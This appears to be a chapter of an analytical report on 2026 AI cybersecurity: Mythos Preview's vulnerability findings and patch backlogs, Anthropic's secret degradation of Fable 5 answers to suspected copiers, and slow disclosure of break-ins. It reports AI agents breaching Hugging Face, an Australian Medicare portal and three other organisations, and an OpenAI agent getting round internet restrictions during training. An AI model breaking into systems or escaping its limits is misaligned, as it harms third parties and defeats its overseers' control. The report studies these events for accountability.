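If the lead over Chinese open-weight models was four to seven months when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it would have run out between early August and early November. By early November, maintainers had not heard about most of the possible flaws and had patched about one in eight of those they knew of.

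Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched about 3.2 flaws a day, up from the roughly 1.5 a day Tuskira counted in the spring, but they received about 21 new reports a day. At that repair rate, the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November would take nearly four years to fix, even if no more arrived.

### The September estimate

The late-August figures are the source of the claim, widely repeated in September, that only about 10% of the flaws had been disclosed (reported privately to a maintainer) and under 1% fixed. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, calculated both shares from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings.

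Garrity counted flaws in open-source projects. His estimate does not cover the more than ten thousand serious flaws that Anthropic and its Glasswing partners had found by May, which were mostly in the partners' own software. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the two numbers that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco had fixed fewer than a hundred of their ten thousand flaws.

The denominator is also too large. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability the model produced, before anyone had checked it. Some are false alarms, and many of the real ones are minor. Maintainers also cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. By late August, they had fixed between 8% and 16% of the flaws reported to them, depending on which count of patches is right.

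Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard listed 421. A flaw's details appear in the ledger only when its disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch, so the ledger may lag behind. He suspects that Anthropic compiled the ledger partly with AI and checked it too little. He has a point about the checking, since in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of one another.

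Counting only the flaws estimated to be real and serious leads to much the same conclusion. In May, Anthropic estimated that its open-source scan had found nearly 3,900 such flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 of them, or about 2%.

Anthropic has not directly answered Garrity's estimate, but in May it gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most flaws were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do the work were overloaded. The first reason stopped applying on 20 August to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 patches on the late-August dashboard were for those flaws, about three quarters of the flaws would still have been open after 90 days. Some of these may have been false alarms or too minor to fix, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports without checking them first, at the maintainers' request.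 Overload, which also affects Anthropic, is the best explanation.

By November outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers. That left up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws in Anthropic's files, though some were duplicates or had already been fixed. Slow disclosure creates a risk because a thief who copied the list would learn what the model had found without needing the model.

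### Whether the head start worked

Glasswing partners probably did better than open-source projects, because a company can patch its own code without waiting for volunteers. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft's regular security updates listed about 100 flaws a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. TechTarget's *Over 600 CVEs* links the rise to models such as Mythos, though Microsoft also has its own flaw-finding system. The number of patches rose less sharply, because one patch often fixes several flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published across all software in June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview.

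*Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that many companies still take weeks or months to install a patch after its release. In the meantime, attackers can use the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Epoch AI found in October that an open Chinese model could turn fixes for Firefox into exploits before users had the update.

Some of the progress did not depend on restricted access. In three weeks, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. Finding flaws was evidently not their main obstacle. Wider access to ordinary models, and more people to check and repair code, might have helped open-source projects more than exclusive access to a stronger model.

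The lead over other American models was also much shorter than the lead over Chinese ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* noted in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind on most of the exploit benchmarks and already on sale to the public. OpenAI's safeguards kept some of that ability from criminals, so the defenders' head start depended partly on a competitor's safeguards.

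Attackers have not obviously used the time better. In an Open Source Security podcast (2026), Garrity said that the number of flaws attackers exploited was not growing from year to year, although the number published had risen sharply. His data cover only the first half of 2026, and they could be explained either by restriction keeping the best models from attackers or by the danger having been exaggerated.

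The head start helped somewhat, because without it attackers could have had the model in April, when even fewer flaws had been fixed. But it was too short for most of the open-source flaws to be fixed, and the figures for partners are too incomplete to show how much of their software is now safer. A longer restriction would help only if repairs also sped up, because models are finding flaws faster than people can fix them.

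### Was Mythos Preview announced for publicity?

A published evaluation can warn defenders, attract customers and spur rivals, and the announcement of Mythos Preview did all three. Officials called in the banks, companies asked for access, and Mistral expanded its work on a competing product. Based on the model of competing AI teams described earlier, publication may also make developers less careful by showing them that a rival is close.

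Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and said the press had repeated it uncritically. Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch because the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on 198 manual reviews. It also noted that one of the showcased flaws, a 16-year-old mistake in the video software FFmpeg, was not critical according to Anthropic's own analysis.

Anthropic benefited, because it was raising its profile in the year it went public, and a product too dangerous to sell is a memorable advertisement for the company's other products. But drafts of a blog post about the model had leaked on 26 March, so Anthropic could no longer keep it secret, and the company had reportedly warned government officials that month. A purely commercial launch would also have sold the model to more customers.

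Whether the claims were true matters more than the motive. By November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real, so the earlier sample of 198 was not misleading about whether the flaws existed. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that the firms probably did not choose which findings to review at random, so the rate for the rest may be lower.

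The claims about severity held up much less well. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Claude gave a critical rating to one flaw in Temporal, a program that coordinates tasks across computers. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need privileged access. A model that reads only the code can't easily tell how people have set up the software.

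The tests by Britain's AISI and the work of Epoch AI described earlier support the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing exploits, but not that it was unmatched for long. TechRadar's *After one month, most partners have each found hundreds* reports the objection that the results may come more from huge amounts of computing power and well-designed procedures than from better reasoning. That would make little difference to a bank, because an attacker could buy the same computing power.

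The announcement was therefore good publicity for a real advance that Anthropic overstated in places. Critics could have settled the dispute sooner with more data, but the missing details were mostly about unpatched flaws. Anthropic partly solves this problem with a ledger, where it publishes a hash for each finding, a short code calculated from the full record. When Anthropic later releases the record, anyone can recalculate the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had written the record by the time it published the hash and has not altered it since, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

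Government tests are even harder to check. The American framework for reviewing frontier models is unpublished and relies on classified results, which a hospital choosing its defences cannot see.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

On 11 June, two days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic apologised for secretly limiting the model's answers to users whom the company suspected of trying to copy it, according to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations.

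A developer has a practical reason for keeping such limits secret. A company that knows it has been caught distilling a model can open new accounts and change its methods. If it doesn't know, it may waste time training its own model on poor answers. To anyone who fears that rivals are catching up by distillation, secret limits look like an easy way to protect a lead.

Secretly giving worse answers to suspected copiers harms users who are wrongly suspected. A company that tests a model before buying it may send thousands of systematic questions, much like someone trying to copy the model. If it gets worse answers without being told, it will underestimate the model or blame its own software for the mistakes. Independent evaluations also become less reliable, including those that governments use to judge who is ahead. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards did not create this uncertainty, because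 Anthropic had disclosed that it would pass those requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic could have announced that it limited suspected copiers, and told affected users that a limit applied, without revealing its detection methods. Some copiers would have adapted, but honest customers could have appealed, and testers would have known which results to discard.

Ferren's warning about losing allies' trust applies to silent limits as much as to sudden bans. The episode is also the clearest case of a developer hiding something from its users because it feared being copied. That fear need not have been about China, since any company would want to stop a domestic competitor from copying its product.

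### How soon people heard about the break-ins

In 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, and the people affected often had to wait for an explanation.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its August technical report. OpenAI told the European Commission in late July, The Indian Express reports, and published its full account on 26 August, 37 days after the discovery.

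OpenAI took much longer to disclose a break-in at an Australian agency. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an online portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. It may not have noticed the break-in for part of that time. But it had a strong reason to search its records for other break-ins from 20 July, when it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and it took another 52 days to tell the government.

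Anthropic's agents breached three organisations during tests that went wrong. The first breach was in April, and the company announced the breaches on 30 July, at least three months later, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic too had told the Commission shortly before announcing them publicly.

The EU may have heard before the public because its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. In the United States, much depended on promises. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity, but that phrase describes a customer's misuse better than a break-in by the company's own agents. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed the US government's own websites over the summer.

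| Incident | When it happened | Earliest dated warning or public notice | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face's own announcement, 16 July | 3 days after the attack ended |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI to the Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Anthropic to the European Commission, late July | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |

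The shortest interval is the one in which the victim did not have to wait for the developer.

### Rivalry or ordinary caution

Competition gives a developer reasons to delay disclosing incidents. Customers may move to a company that has disclosed none, and a government that regards the developer as a national champion may prefer not to embarrass it. The summer's incidents came while both companies were competing for government work and OpenAI was preparing its next model.

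But rivalry doesn't explain the longest delay well. OpenAI could have privately warned the Australian government without telling Anthropic or a Chinese developer anything useful, and officials could then have looked for damage and closed the way in. Uncertainty about what had happened, legal advice or embarrassment would explain the silence better.

Companies outside any AI race have also been slow to disclose problems. In 2017 the American credit agency Equifax announced a huge theft of personal data 40 days after discovering it. Uber hid a data breach for about a year. Investigations also take time, even without competitive pressure. In October, AISI, which has no product to protect, published its investigation of an attack that Mythos 5 had attempted during a British test about three months earlier.

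OpenAI disclosed an incident much faster later in the year. On 20 September one of its agents got round restrictions on internet access during training, and the company had reported it by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India. Competition had not eased since the summer, but OpenAI now faced a Senate investigation and questions from regulators, and had already admitted to earlier incidents. The September incident may also have been simpler to investigate. Still, the contrast suggests that outside scrutiny affects the speed of disclosure more than the intensity of competition does.

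Ordinary caution is therefore enough to explain the delays, although rivalry may also have contributed. The companies' internal records could resolve this, because they would show when each company discovered a break-in, who wanted to wait and what reasons they gave. The AI Office has asked both companies about the incidents and can demand such documents.

Delays in disclosure are more dangerous when governments suspect each other, whatever the cause. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing can help only if companies report incidents to their own government in time, and an 84-day wait would make it useless.
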